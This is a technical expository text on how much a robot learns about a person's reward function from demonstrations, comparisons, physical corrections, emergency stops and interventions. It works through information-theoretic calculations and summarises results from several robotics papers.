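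Even informative steps can reveal some of the same information. Suppose a route passes two junctions where the person chooses between red and blue, with a 10% error rate at each and no prior information about which colour they prefer. The first choice yields 0.53 bits. The second adds only 0.21 bits because it mostly confirms the first.

In simulations, Bajgar and colleagues found that a whole demonstration, which averaged 8.8 steps, was more useful than one action in one state but less useful than the same number of actions in states the robot had picked separately. On the grid with the jail, where the robot had to learn the rewards of only three kinds of terrain, a few states held almost all the information, and asking for a single action worked nearly as well as asking for a trajectory.

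### Fisher information in many directions

The Fisher information of a demonstration follows from the same steps as that of a comparison. With a linear reward, the Boltzmann model gives

log P(ξ | θ) = β θ · Φ(ξ) − log Z(θ)

where the logarithm is natural and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β θ · Φ(ξ′)) over every trajectory ξ′ in the choice set. The gradient of log Z(θ) with respect to θ is β times the average of Φ over the trajectories this person would produce. The gradient of the whole expression is therefore β(Φ(ξ) − E[Φ]), the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same difference, with β set to 1, as the quantity that a learner follows uphill to fit the reward. Multiply the gradient by its own transpose and average over demonstrations:

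Fisher information = β² · Cov(Φ)

Cov(Φ) is the covariance matrix of the trajectory features across the person's possible demonstrations. If the choice set contains only two trajectories, Cov(Φ) equals p(1 − p) · d dᵀ, the previous section's formula for a comparison, which covers a single direction. With more trajectories, the covariance can cover as many directions as there are features.

If the person can attach any value to each of the eight goals, the reward function has eight parameters. When the true values are nearly equal, a comparison of the first two goals carries β²/2 of Fisher information in the direction that separates their values and none in any perpendicular direction. A demonstration carries only β²/8 in that direction, but it carries the same amount in each of seven mutually perpendicular directions, including that one, for a total of 7β²/8. The comparison is therefore four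 times as informative about the difference between the first two goals, but the demonstration reveals something about the difference between every pair.

Neither reveals anything about the eighth direction, which raises all eight values by the same amount. The coloured grid also has a direction that demonstrations reveal nothing about if people consider only shortest routes. Each such route lands on exactly 17 coloured cells before the goal, so adding a constant to all four colour values changes every route's reward by the same amount. Demonstrations then give information about at most three of the four directions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that these uninformative directions are the same whatever the true θ is, and that two parameter vectors predict identical demonstrations exactly when their difference is one of these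 directions. More demonstrations of the same task therefore cannot reveal the missing direction. Learning it requires a different task or a choice set that includes longer routes.

Their equations also connect the whole-trajectory model of Jeon and colleagues with the step-by-step model of Ghosal and colleagues. If no move goes astray, the two give the same probabilities, provided that the value of each action takes the person's own later noise into account. The Fisher information then splits into a sum over steps, much like the chain rule. A step contributes when the possible actions lead to different expected features for the rest of the trajectory. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write β for the inverse of the rationality coefficient, so their formula has β⁻² where this one has β².)

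They also calculate how quickly the error falls. Suppose the person follows the model, every move has its intended result, and θ has d parameters. After a large number n of demonstrations, the average squared error, weighted by the Fisher information of one demonstration, is about d/n. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the typical error. They prove that no estimation method can do better by more than a constant factor.

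The Fisher information approaches zero for very large β, as it does for a comparison of a fixed pair. A perfect demonstrator with a single best route shows that route every time. The first demonstration may still remove several bits of uncertainty by ruling out distant candidates, but repeating it cannot refine the estimate.

### The sum over every trajectory

Z(θ) is often hard to compute. It has two terms for a comparison, but for a demonstration it has one for every trajectory the person could have shown, and the robot has to compute a new sum for every candidate θ. On a small grid, a program can compute the sum by working backwards from the goal, without listing the routes. For a robot arm, the sum becomes an integral over all possible motions.

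*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) calls the resulting inference doubly intractable. Standard sampling methods avoid the normalising constant in Bayes' rule but leave Z(θ) in place. Earlier work ignored Z(θ), estimated it from sampled trajectories or replaced it with the reward of the best trajectory. Jeon and colleagues list further approximations that model the reward only near the demonstrated trajectory.

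Bıyık and colleagues leave the sum out in their 2020 paper. The belief update that they print, both as an equation and in their algorithm, is

P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β θ · ΣΦ(ξ_D)) · P(θ)

where the sum in the exponent runs over the demonstrations. It starts from the statement that P(ξ | θ) is proportional to exp(β θ · Φ(ξ)). This is correct when θ is fixed and ξ varies, because Z(θ) is then a constant. But Bayes' rule compares different values of θ for one fixed ξ, and Z(θ) changes from one to the next.

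Omitting Z(θ) does no harm in the eight-goal example, because Z(θ) is exp(β) + 7 for every candidate. In other cases, the omission can make the update favor one candidate over another when the demonstration gives no evidence for either. Suppose that every route on a grid crosses exactly three green cells, so a demonstration cannot reveal whether the person likes green. The candidates θ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and θ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) differ only in the value of green. At β = 1, the update without Z(θ) multiplies the probability of the first candidate relative to the second by exp(3), or about 20. Z(θ) is also larger for the first candidate by the same factor, so including it cancels the change and leaves their relative probability as it was.

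*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) calls this calibration. With the normalising sum, a reward function doesn't become more probable by raising the reward of every trajectory, and shifting all the features by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues' one-bit limit for comparisons doesn't depend on their demonstration update, but any beliefs computed from that update do.

### When perfect rationality reveals less

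In the eight-goal example, noise can only reduce what a demonstration reveals, because each candidate has its own best trajectory and a perfect demonstration already removes all 3 bits of uncertainty. Noise can help when several candidates share a best trajectory. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that in some problems a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about θ while an irrational one reveals everything, if the robot models the irrationality correctly.

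They measure the information in the person's policy, the full rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are only |A|^|S| deterministic policies. If the policy is deterministic and there are |Θ| possible reward settings, the information therefore cannot exceed the smaller of log |Θ| and |S| log |A|. With four actions and five states, for example, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, so the second limit is 10 bits.

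A rational person can provide zero bits in a problem where some irrational person reaches the upper limit (Proposition 1). In the proof, one action gives a reward of θ in every state and all other actions give zero. Since θ is always positive, a rational person always takes the rewarded action and reveals nothing about the value of θ. The irrational person has a numbered list of all possible policies and follows the one whose number is θ, so the choice of policy is in effect a code for θ. Chan and colleagues concede that such irrationality is contrived.

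Proposition 2 replaces the code with ordinary Boltzmann noise. Its example has one state and two actions, the first worth θ and the second worth 0, where θ is a whole number from 1 to |Θ|. A rational person always takes the first action. A Boltzmann person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for each θ, so anyone who knew β and the exact probability could solve for θ. The policy therefore contains log |Θ| bits about θ, however large |Θ| is.

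The robot sees only actions, not their probabilities, and one action chosen from two options carries at most one bit, by the same proof as for a comparison. It can carry far less. With eight equally likely values of θ and β = 1, the policy contains 3 bits, but a single action yields 0.09. A person with θ = 7 picks the worthless action about once in 1,100 choices, and one with θ = 8 about once in 3,000, so the robot would need thousands of choices to tell them apart. The proposition therefore gives the information available from unlimited observation of a person whose β the robot already knows. It does not imply that a noisy demonstration is more informative than a perfect one in general.

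Learning θ can be useful even when the first action is best whatever θ is. Chan and colleagues show this with another construction, in which the robot has to use what it learned in new environments. In each one, it chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble worth θ if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The chance of success in environment i is 2/(2i + 1), so the gamble is worthwhile only if θ is at least i. The robot needs to know θ exactly to act well in all of these environments, but a rational person in the original environment would have revealed nothing about it.

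Their simulations used sampled behaviour, so they are a better test of what a robot could learn from a demonstration. They generated 20 random problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states each had a reward that could take four values, which makes 64 reward settings, or 6 bits. Simulated people produced trajectories of 3, 15 and 30 steps, and the robot applied Bayes' rule exactly, with the correct model of each person. The simulated flaws included Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness, optimism about chance events, and a distorted perception of gains and losses known as prospect bias.

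With enough data, every kind of irrationality except prospect bias had at least one setting that was more informative than perfect rationality, and the differences were largest at 30 steps. Optimism did best, followed by a setting that made people treat all possible outcomes of an action as nearly equally likely, and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Trajectory length matters because a 30-step trajectory through 10 states has to revisit some of them. A rational person with one best action does the same thing on every visit, so by the chain rule the later visits add no information. A noisy person may choose differently each time, and how often they choose each action shows how far apart the actions are in value. The statistical test somewhat favors irrationality because it used the best setting of each type, selected from the same results.

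Even without any randomness, a short-sighted person's route can reveal more about the reward than a rational person's. In one grid, a rational person always detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a closer reward is worth 0 or 1. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the closer reward when it is worth 1, so their route reveals its value.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car has to merge between two slower ones. The robot considered four possible weights for keeping to the target speed (0.5, 1, 2 and 4), so it began with 2 bits of uncertainty, or 1.386 nats. (A nat is the unit that comes from natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.)

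| Driver's planning horizon | Information gain in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 1.00 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.81 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.01 |

With the longest horizon, the driver merged between the two cars under all four weights, so the robot learned almost nothing. With the shorter horizons, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake. The first two gains are close to what two distinguishable behaviours would give, which is 1 bit if two of the four weights led to overtaking and h(1/4) = 0.81 bits if only one did.

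These figures depend partly on a noise model that Chan and colleagues had to invent. Their driver optimised its path without randomness, so they assumed that the observed features are normally distributed around those of the best path. The robot also knew the driver's planning horizon exactly, whereas inference with a wrong model of the person can do worse than no inference.

In a second test, they estimated a single reward function from the driving for a speed weight of 1. The estimate was closest in direction to the true parameters for the 3-step driver, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.940 for the 5-step driver and 0.350 for the 7-step driver. But a car optimising the estimated reward drove best when the estimate came from the 5-step driver, with 98% of the best possible return on their scale, compared with 94% for the 3-step driver and 86% for the 7-step driver.

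*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that when a learner observes several worse experts as well as an optimal one, the additional experts can greatly reduce the set of reward functions that fit. The optimal expert shows which behaviour is best, and the others can help to show how much worse the alternatives are.

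## Calculation: corrections and emergency stops

When a person pushes a robot's arm onto a different path, the robot observes one push and has to guess what else the person might have done. If the person chose this push over every other possible push, it can carry several bits, like a short demonstration. If the person only wanted something better than the robot's planned path, the push is a comparison between two paths and carries at most one bit.

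### Two models of a push

Jeon and colleagues describe both models. In the first, the choice set contains every displacement Δq that the person could have applied to the robot at time t. The grounding function turns a displacement into the path closest to the robot's planned path, ξ_R, that keeps the same start and end and passes through the new point:

minimise ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²_A subject to ξ(0) = ξ_R(0), ξ(T) = ξ_R(T), ξ(t) = ξ_R(t) + Δq

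The solution is

ψ(Δq) = ξ_R + A⁻¹ [λ, 0, …, Δq, …, 0, γ]ᵀ

The vector in brackets has one entry per time step. It is zero except at the moment of the push and at the two ends, where λ and γ take whatever values keep the endpoints in place. The matrix A defines what "closest" means, and its inverse spreads the push over the neighbouring time steps. (In general the middle entry also needs a scale factor, so that the path passes exactly through the new point.)

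Suppose a path has five points and the person lifts the middle one by 10 cm. With the ordinary measure of distance, the closest path lifts only that point, leaving a spike. Jeon and colleagues suggest A = KᵀK, where K takes differences between consecutive points, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring points' displacements. For the spike, this is 10² + 10² = 200. Lifting the two neighbours by 5 cm as well reduces it to 4 × 5² = 100, which is the minimum, so the robot infers that the person chose a path that rises and falls gradually.

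*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) treats a path of this kind as the one the person intended and uses it to update the reward parameters. If someone pushes the arm down to make it carry coffee closer to the table, the robot keeps the coffee low afterwards. This method needed fewer corrections than one that deforms the current path without learning about the reward.

In the second model, which Jeon and colleagues call improvement, the choice set contains only the corrected path and ξ_R.

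To compare the two, suppose the person can push the arm in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. The robot starts with equal probability on eight reward functions, each favouring a different direction. A push adds a reward equal to the cosine of its angle from the favoured direction, which is 1 in that direction, 0 at right angles to it and −1 in the opposite direction. The planned path has a reward of 0.

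If the person makes no mistakes, they push in the favoured direction under the first model, and the robot gains all 3 bits. Under the second model, the robot gains 0.75 bits out of a possible 1. A push to the north rules out the reward functions that favour south, south-east and south-west. It also halves the weight of those that favour east and west, because a person with either preference would find the two paths equally good and choose at random. This leaves 2.25 of the original 3 bits of uncertainty.

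| β | Chosen from eight pushes | Merely preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 5 | 1.71 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 0.30 bits | 0.08 bits |

A robot learns more from the same push under the first model, but only if people choose the way that model assumes. If someone instead picks at random among the three directions that improve the path, a robot using the noise-free first model would be certain of a single reward function and wrong two times out of three, whereas a robot using the second model would never discard the right one.

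Mehta and Losey take an intermediate approach in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot learns to score the corrected segment above both the original segment and random smooth deformations of the correction. In the example, comparing a northward push with its two neighbours, north-east and north-west, is enough to identify the reward function if the person makes no mistakes. But the designer decides how many deformations to sample, and the person never saw any of them. If the robot counted each comparison as an independent answer, the designer could make it arbitrarily confident from a single push by sampling more deformations. Mehta and Losey use the number of comparisons to weight the feedback types, and give all types equal weight in their experiments.

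### Why corrections are local

In the rug example, a correction reveals nothing about the value of reaching the goal, although a demonstration did. The grounding function fixes the end of the path, so every path the person could have produced ends at the same point. The value of the goal therefore adds the same amount to the reward of each option and cancels out of the Boltzmann formula, whatever β is. Because the goal feature doesn't vary over the choice set, its row and column in the Fisher information matrix, β² · Cov(Φ), are zero.

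A push also reveals little about anything it barely changes. Halving the length of all eight pushes in the example would halve every difference in reward, which has the same effect as halving β. At β = 1, the gain would fall from 0.30 bits to 0.09.

### Emergency stops

The information in a stop depends on the choice set in the same way. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the planned trajectory first and then picks a stopping time t between 0 and T. Each option grounds to the part of the trajectory before the stop:

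P(t | θ) = exp(β · r(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σₖ exp(β · r(ξ₀:ₖ))

There are T + 1 options, so for T = 20 the limit is log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits. Jeon and colleagues model a stop as a choice between pressing the button and doing nothing, which has a limit of 1 bit.

A stop will usually reveal much less than 4.39 bits, because few stopping times can be the best. Suppose the planned route crosses 10 red cells and then 10 yellow ones, and the robot considers every direction of the vector (red value, yellow value) equally likely. A person who makes no mistakes will stop the robot at the start, after the tenth cell or not until the end. No pair of values makes any of the other 18 times the best. These three choices have probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, so the information gain is 1.56 bits.

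If the person stops this robot after the tenth cell, the first model implies that they like red and dislike yellow. That leaves a quarter of the candidates, so it removes 2 bits of uncertainty. If the only options are stopping now or carrying on, the same press shows that they dislike yellow and removes 1 bit. It gives no information about red, because stopping earlier was not in the choice set.

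The two papers also model a stop differently. In Ghosal and colleagues' paper, a stop ends the run, while in Jeon and colleagues' paper, the robot stays where it is for the remaining time. This difference can reverse what the robot infers. Suppose the reward depends only on the number of time steps spent on a rug. The robot is standing on the rug with ten steps left, and it plans to spend four of them on the rug, when the person stops it. If the run ends, the stop avoided four steps on the rug, so the robot infers that the person dislikes it being there. If the robot stays put, the stop led to ten steps on the rug instead of four, so the robot infers that the person likes it being there.

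### What silence reveals

In the two-option model, not pressing the button counts as choosing the planned path over stopping. The robot usually expects this choice, so each instance reveals little. But a robot that works all day observes many of them, and their effect adds up.

Even a deliberate choice not to intervene is weaker evidence than approval, since a clumsy route to the goal may still be better than none. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) makes the general point that avoiding interventions need not determine the behaviour the person wants. A method that learns only to avoid interventions did well when the interventions were highly informative and worse as they became less informative. *MILE* (2025) criticises two earlier methods that train directly on whatever the robot did while nobody intervened, and instead models the person's decision to intervene.

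When a person can intervene in several ways, the options they don't use can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot near lava or switch it off. If every possible correction led through lava and the person switched the robot off, the robot could be more confident that lava was bad. If the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off, the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered, which it could not have learned from the correction alone. A robot that took into account the choice between correcting and switching off had lower regret in new environments, and its advantage grew as the simulated person made that choice more rationally.

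This works only if the person deliberately chose which kind of feedback to give. When the simulated person picked at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice ended up far from the correct belief and had high regret. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly between feedback types.

Silence can also mislead for a simpler reason, which is that the person may not be watching. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% estimate that the person objects to it crossing a rug. It assumes that someone who objects will intervene 90% of the time, and that someone who doesn't will intervene by mistake 5% of the time. After three silent crossings, the robot lowers its estimate to 0.1%. If the person was looking away half the time, the correct estimate is 15%.

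Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options the person had. They tested this on demonstrations, but the same reasoning applies to a person who can't reach the button. In one grid, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, and so demonstrated a long one that touched lava. The robot interpreted this as if the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It inferred a badly wrong reward function, with a regret of 0.666 relative to a robot that used the real choice set.

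In their randomised tests, the median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong choice set often did no harm. The worst cases arose when the person had options the robot didn't know about, the robot assumed options the person didn't have, and the best option was one of those the robot wrongly assumed. The robot could then take the person's choice for the worst one available and come to believe the opposite of the truth.

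*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed a study in which 120 people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put a block into a matching hole, and could take hold of the arm at any time. Many intervened only when the robot had almost finished, so a robot that treated the first three-quarters of the motion as approved would often have been wrong.

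An earlier analysis of the study had found that people sometimes made unnecessary corrections, particularly when the robot seemed competent, so an intervention was not always evidence of a mistake. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict interventions from the efficiency of the robot's path alone, the standard assumption in this field. It consistently did worse than one that used seven features of the motion, including how directly the arm was heading for the hole and how readable its intention was.

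### Learning from when a person intervenes

If people intervene when the robot's behaviour becomes unacceptable to them, the timing is also evidence about θ. By the chain rule, it adds I(θ; timing | push), the information the timing gives about θ once the push is known.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this extra term helped them infer which spot the person was steering towards. When their model was given only where the person grasped the arm and the direction in which they began to move it, adding the timing improved its estimate, as long as the correction came in the first 90% of the path. When later corrections were included, the timing made the estimate worse, because a person who grasps the arm that late is already close to the hole. Timing also added nothing once the model was given the point where the person let go, since most people let go almost exactly at the goal.

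Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, followed this up with 876 corrections from the same 120 people, all from the first 90% of the robot's path, and turned each into pairs in which one behaviour is better than another. A correction can supply such pairs in several ways:

- The corrected path as a whole is better than the rest of the robot's plan.
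- At each of 30 matching points, the corrected path is better than the plan.
- Before the intervention, each moment is worse than the one before it.
- Before the intervention, the behaviour improves up to some peak and then gets worse.

They trained a neural network on each set of pairs to score the robot's behaviour, and tested it on corrections not used in training. One test was to infer which of 2,501 possible spots was the goal. The score for this test is the divergence from a narrow distribution around the true goal, where 0 is perfect and a robot with no information about the goal would get roughly 2.8. The other test was to predict how many seconds remained before the person would intervene.

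| Source of the pairs | Divergence from the true goal | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected path | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| 30 points along the corrected path | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

Thirty local pairs were far more useful for finding the goal than one pair of whole paths, although the result for whole paths varied widely between runs. The behaviour before the intervention also revealed a good deal about the goal, and gave the best forecasts. Shuffling the scores made the forecasts worse for all but one method, which confirms that their order mattered. Most methods did about as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data.

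A model that combined the steady decline with the 30 points did well on both tests but did not significantly beat the best single source on either. So the timing and the push each contain useful information, but there is only weak evidence that they contain different information about the goal. The training also used the true goals, so the table shows how well a trained network can read a correction, not how much a robot that starts from nothing would learn from one. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so they have not shown whether people would then have to correct it less.

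### Editing the scene instead of the path

A push changes many features at once. If someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been the reason for the push. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, proposed that the person move the laptop instead, in a virtual copy of the scene. The robot repeats the same motion while the person edits the scene until the motion is acceptable. Every feature of the robot's own motion then has the same value before and after the edits, so it cancels, as the goal does in a push.

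Suppose a cup stands beside the laptop, and the robot thinks the person is equally likely to care about one or the other. A push that moves the arm equally far from both is equally probable in either case, so it carries no information about which object matters. If the person instead moves the laptop and leaves the cup, and this edit is noise-free, it reveals which object matters and so carries one bit of information.

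Ngui and colleagues tested this case with three models of their own and an existing method that learns new features when a person moves the robot from bad positions to better ones. When trained on robot movements, all four learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had first stood, instead of tying the cost to the laptop. When trained on scene edits, the model that described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the true preference. The two models that inferred the relations between objects marked too wide an area as bad, and the existing method failed.

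Without the cup, all four learned to avoid the laptop from robot movements, so scene edits are most useful when the scene is ambiguous. Because the robot's motion stays fixed, edits reveal nothing about how fast it should move or what posture it should hold. A push can reveal these, which is why Ngui and colleagues want to use both. They made all the edits themselves and have not yet run a study with users. A person who tidied the whole desk, instead of moving only the object that bothered them, would bring the ambiguity back.

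## Calculation: why a well-chosen comparison can overtake a demonstration

On their coloured grid, Ghosal and colleagues found that the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration when β was low. This is surprising because, if β is the same for both, a demonstration would seem to always reveal more, since the person chooses from every available option instead of only two. To explain the result, they built a toy environment with exact formulas for how much a demonstration and a comparison each reveal.

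### A person who cares about one feature

Suppose a person cares about only one of N features of a robot's motion, such as its speed, height or distance from the wall. The person wants either more or less of that feature, so there are 2N possible reward functions, and the robot assigns them equal probability.

Every option changes one feature. Each feature has two extreme options and 2K cautious ones. For speed, the extreme options are the fastest and slowest motions, and the cautious ones are K slightly fast and K slightly slow motions. If the person cares about speed and wants more of it, the fastest motion has reward R₁ and the slowest −R₁, while the slightly fast motions have reward R₂ and the slightly slow ones −R₂. Options that change any other feature all have reward R₃, regardless of the direction or size of the change. Ghosal and colleagues require only that R₁ > R₂ > R₃ > 0.

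The paper does not give the values used for its plot, where the crossover is near β = 1. The calculation below uses N = 4, K = 10, R₁ = 2, R₂ = 1 and R₃ = 0.5. That gives 8 reward functions, or 3 bits of uncertainty, and 88 options. For a person who wants more speed, the options and the choices of a demonstrator with β = 1 are as follows.

| Option | How many | Reward | Share of demonstrations at β = 1 |
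|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1 | 2 | 5.0% |
| Slightly fast | 10 | 1 | 18.5% |
| Changes another feature | 66 | 0.5 | 73.9% |
| Slightly slow | 10 | −1 | 2.5% |
| Slowest | 1 | −2 | 0.1% |

The fastest motion is the most probable single option, but 66 mediocre options together attract far more choices than one excellent option does. (A demonstration here is a single choice from the whole set, as in the model of Jeon and colleagues.)

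### Counting the bits

After a demonstration, the robot weights each reward function by exp(β × the reward it gives the chosen option). The normalising sum is the same for all eight reward functions, so it cancels. If the person chose an extreme option, the weights are exp(βR₁), exp(−βR₁) and 2(N − 1) copies of exp(βR₃). After a cautious option, R₂ takes the place of R₁. Write the total of these weights as

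E(R) = exp(βR) + exp(−βR) + 2(N − 1) exp(βR₃)

and let H(R) be the entropy of the belief that results from dividing each weight by E(R). The probability that the demonstrator picks an extreme option is

P = E(R₁) / [E(R₁) + K · E(R₂)]

and so

demonstration gain = log₂(2N) − P · H(R₁) − (1 − P) · H(R₂)

At β = 1, a demonstration of an extreme option gives the robot 0.489 bits, but the demonstrator picks one only 11.8% of the time. The other 88.2% of demonstrations show cautious options and give 0.113 bits each, so a demonstration gives 0.158 bits on average.

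For the comparison, Ghosal and colleagues have the robot offer the two extremes of one feature, such as the fastest and the slowest motion. With probability 1/N the person cares about that feature, and then picks the better extreme with probability s = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βR₁)). Otherwise both options are worth R₃ and the person picks at random. With h as the binary entropy,

comparison gain = (1/N) × [1 − h(s)]

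At β = 1, s is 98.2%, so a person who cares about speed would reveal 0.87 bits if asked about speed. The robot has only a one-in-four chance of asking about the right feature, so the comparison yields 0.218 bits on average, which is still more than the demonstration yields.

| β | Demonstrator picks the best option | Demonstration | Comparison of two extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 0.014 bits | 0.040 bits |
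| 1 | 5.0% | 0.158 bits | 0.218 bits |
| 1.25 | 7.0% | 0.233 bits | 0.236 bits |
| 2 | 17.7% | 0.596 bits | 0.249 bits |
| 5 | 90.6% | 2.80 bits | 0.25 bits |

The demonstration and the comparison are about equally informative just above β = 1.25. Below that, the comparison reveals more because it removes the cautious options. Above it, the demonstrator finds the best option often enough to reveal both the feature and the preferred direction, while the comparison is limited to a quarter of a bit because it tests the wrong feature three times out of four.

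Removing options can add information. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, so a demonstrator who happens to choose the fastest or the slowest motion has chosen between them exactly as in a comparison. At β = 1, only about 3% of demonstrations are one of these two motions. The rest also carry information, but most of it is weak. A comparison makes the person give the choice that the robot would learn the most from, so part of its advantage comes from the robot's selection of the question.

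### A better pair

Ghosal and colleagues considered only opposite extremes of one feature, and noted that this gives a lower bound on what the best comparison could achieve. In this example, the bound is not tight. The robot could also offer extremes of two different features, such as the fastest motion and the highest one. The probability that the person cares about one of the two is now 2/N, twice as high as before. The drawback is that the rewards are closer together. Someone who wants speed values the fastest motion at 2 and the highest at 0.5, a gap of 1.5, whereas someone who wants the robot to go slowly sees a gap of 2.5 in the other direction. The gain is

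(1/N) × [2 − h(s₁) − h(s₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities of a correct choice when the gaps are R₁ − R₃ and R₁ + R₃.

At β = 0.25, this mixed pair yields only 0.023 bits, less than the opposite pair, because a noisy person needs a large gap in reward to choose reliably. From about β = 0.9, the mixed pair yields more than the opposite pair. At β = 1.25 it yields 0.296 bits, compared with 0.233 for the demonstration. The demonstration does not catch up with the best comparison until β = 1.57, but it catches up with the opposite pair at 1.25, so a robot that searched only opposite pairs would ask for demonstrations too early.

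### When there is only one feature

If N = 1, the comparison cannot be about the wrong feature, and Ghosal and colleagues state that it reveals more than the demonstration at every finite β above 0. Only two reward functions remain, "more" and "less". If a demonstrator picks the fastest motion, the robot's odds in favour of "more" become exp(2βR₁) to 1, the same as after a comparison in which the person chose the fastest motion. If the demonstrator picks a slightly fast motion, the odds are only exp(2βR₂) to 1. So no demonstration leaves the robot more certain than the comparison would, and demonstrations of less extreme motions leave it less certain. At β = 1 the comparison yields 0.87 bits and the demonstration 0.55. As β grows without limit, both approach the maximum of one bit.

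A comparison can also reveal more than a demonstration when there are four features but the robot already knows which one matters. At β = 1, comparing the two extremes of that feature yields 0.87 bits. A demonstration yields 0.14 bits, because three-quarters of the time the person picks an option that changes some other feature, which reveals nothing. The crossover therefore depends on the robot's beliefs as well as the task, and it can move or vanish as the robot learns.

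### A rule for very noisy people

The toy environment has convenient symmetries that real tasks lack. Ghosal and colleagues don't give a general rule for which type of feedback reveals the most about the reward function, but one follows from the Boltzmann formula when β is small.

Let the choice set contain M options, and let a(c, θ) be the reward of option c minus the mean reward of all M options, both under the parameters θ. Subtracting the mean does not change the choice probabilities. For small β, exp(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, and the Boltzmann formula becomes

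P(c | θ) ≈ (1/M) × [1 + β · a(c, θ)]

The robot's forecast, P(c), is the average of this probability over θ, so the two probabilities differ by β/M times the difference between a(c, θ) and its average over θ.

Information gain is the average over θ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(c | θ) and P(c), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. When they are close, Huang and Zheng (2012), in *Linear Information Coupling Problems*, show that the divergence is approximately half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the probability of that outcome. (Information theorists call a channel "very noisy" when its output depends only weakly on its input, and *Linear Universal Decoding for Compound Channels* (2008) uses the same approximation for that case.) Here each probability is close to 1/M. Substituting it, averaging over θ and dividing by ln 2 to convert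 to bits gives

information gain ≈ β² / (2 ln 2) × average over options of Var[a(c, θ)]

The variance is across the reward functions that the robot considers possible. An option contributes a lot if the robot is very unsure how its reward differs from the average option's, and nothing if that difference is the same under every candidate θ.

In a comparison, the mean reward lies halfway between the two options, so each of them is half the reward difference Δ away from it. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four:

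information gain ≈ β² / (8 ln 2) × Var(Δ)

At high noise, the best comparison therefore reveals more than a demonstration if the variance of its reward difference is more than four times the demonstration's average variance. In the toy environment, an extreme option has a variance of 1.047 and a cautious one 0.297. Since 80 of the 88 options are cautious, the average is 0.365, and four times this is 1.46. The difference between the fastest and slowest motions has a variance of 4, so this comparison should reveal about 2.7 times as much as the demonstration. At β = 0.25, the exact ratio is 2.9.

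The rule predicts the ratio better than the amounts. At β = 0.25, it gives 0.045 bits for the comparison and 0.016 for the demonstration, while the exact values are 0.040 and 0.014. By β = 1 it is too inaccurate to use as an estimate, giving 0.72 bits for a comparison that yields 0.218.

### What the crossover depends on

For the toy environment, the rule reduces to a condition on its five parameters. When β is small, the comparison of opposite extremes wins if

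K/(K + 1) × (R₁² − R₂²) > (N − 1)/N × R₃²

If N is at least 2, a perfect demonstration yields at least 2 bits, more than any comparison can. So whenever this condition holds, the demonstration must overtake the comparison at some higher β.

With K = 0, the left side is zero and the demonstration is slightly more informative. Adding one slightly fast and one slightly slow option, and a similar pair for each of the other features, is enough to make the comparison more informative. More cautious options also raise the β at which the demonstration overtakes the comparison of opposite extremes. With K = 100 instead of 10, this happens at a β of about 1.65.

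The number of features, N, has only a small effect on the crossover. Ghosal and colleagues explain that N must be low enough for the comparison to reveal more than the demonstration, because the robot has to guess which feature to ask about. But more features also give the demonstrator more irrelevant options to choose by mistake, and at high noise the two effects nearly cancel. Raising N from 4 to 16 lowers the crossover only from 1.25 to about 1.2.

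Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features and the robot is equally uncertain about θ in every direction, as it is at the start on the coloured grid. At high noise, the comparison then reveals more than the demonstration if half the distance between its two trajectories' features is greater than the root-mean-square distance of a random trajectory's features from their average. In many tasks, random trajectories have similar features because variations along the way cancel out, but the robot can find two trajectories that differ consistently from start to finish.

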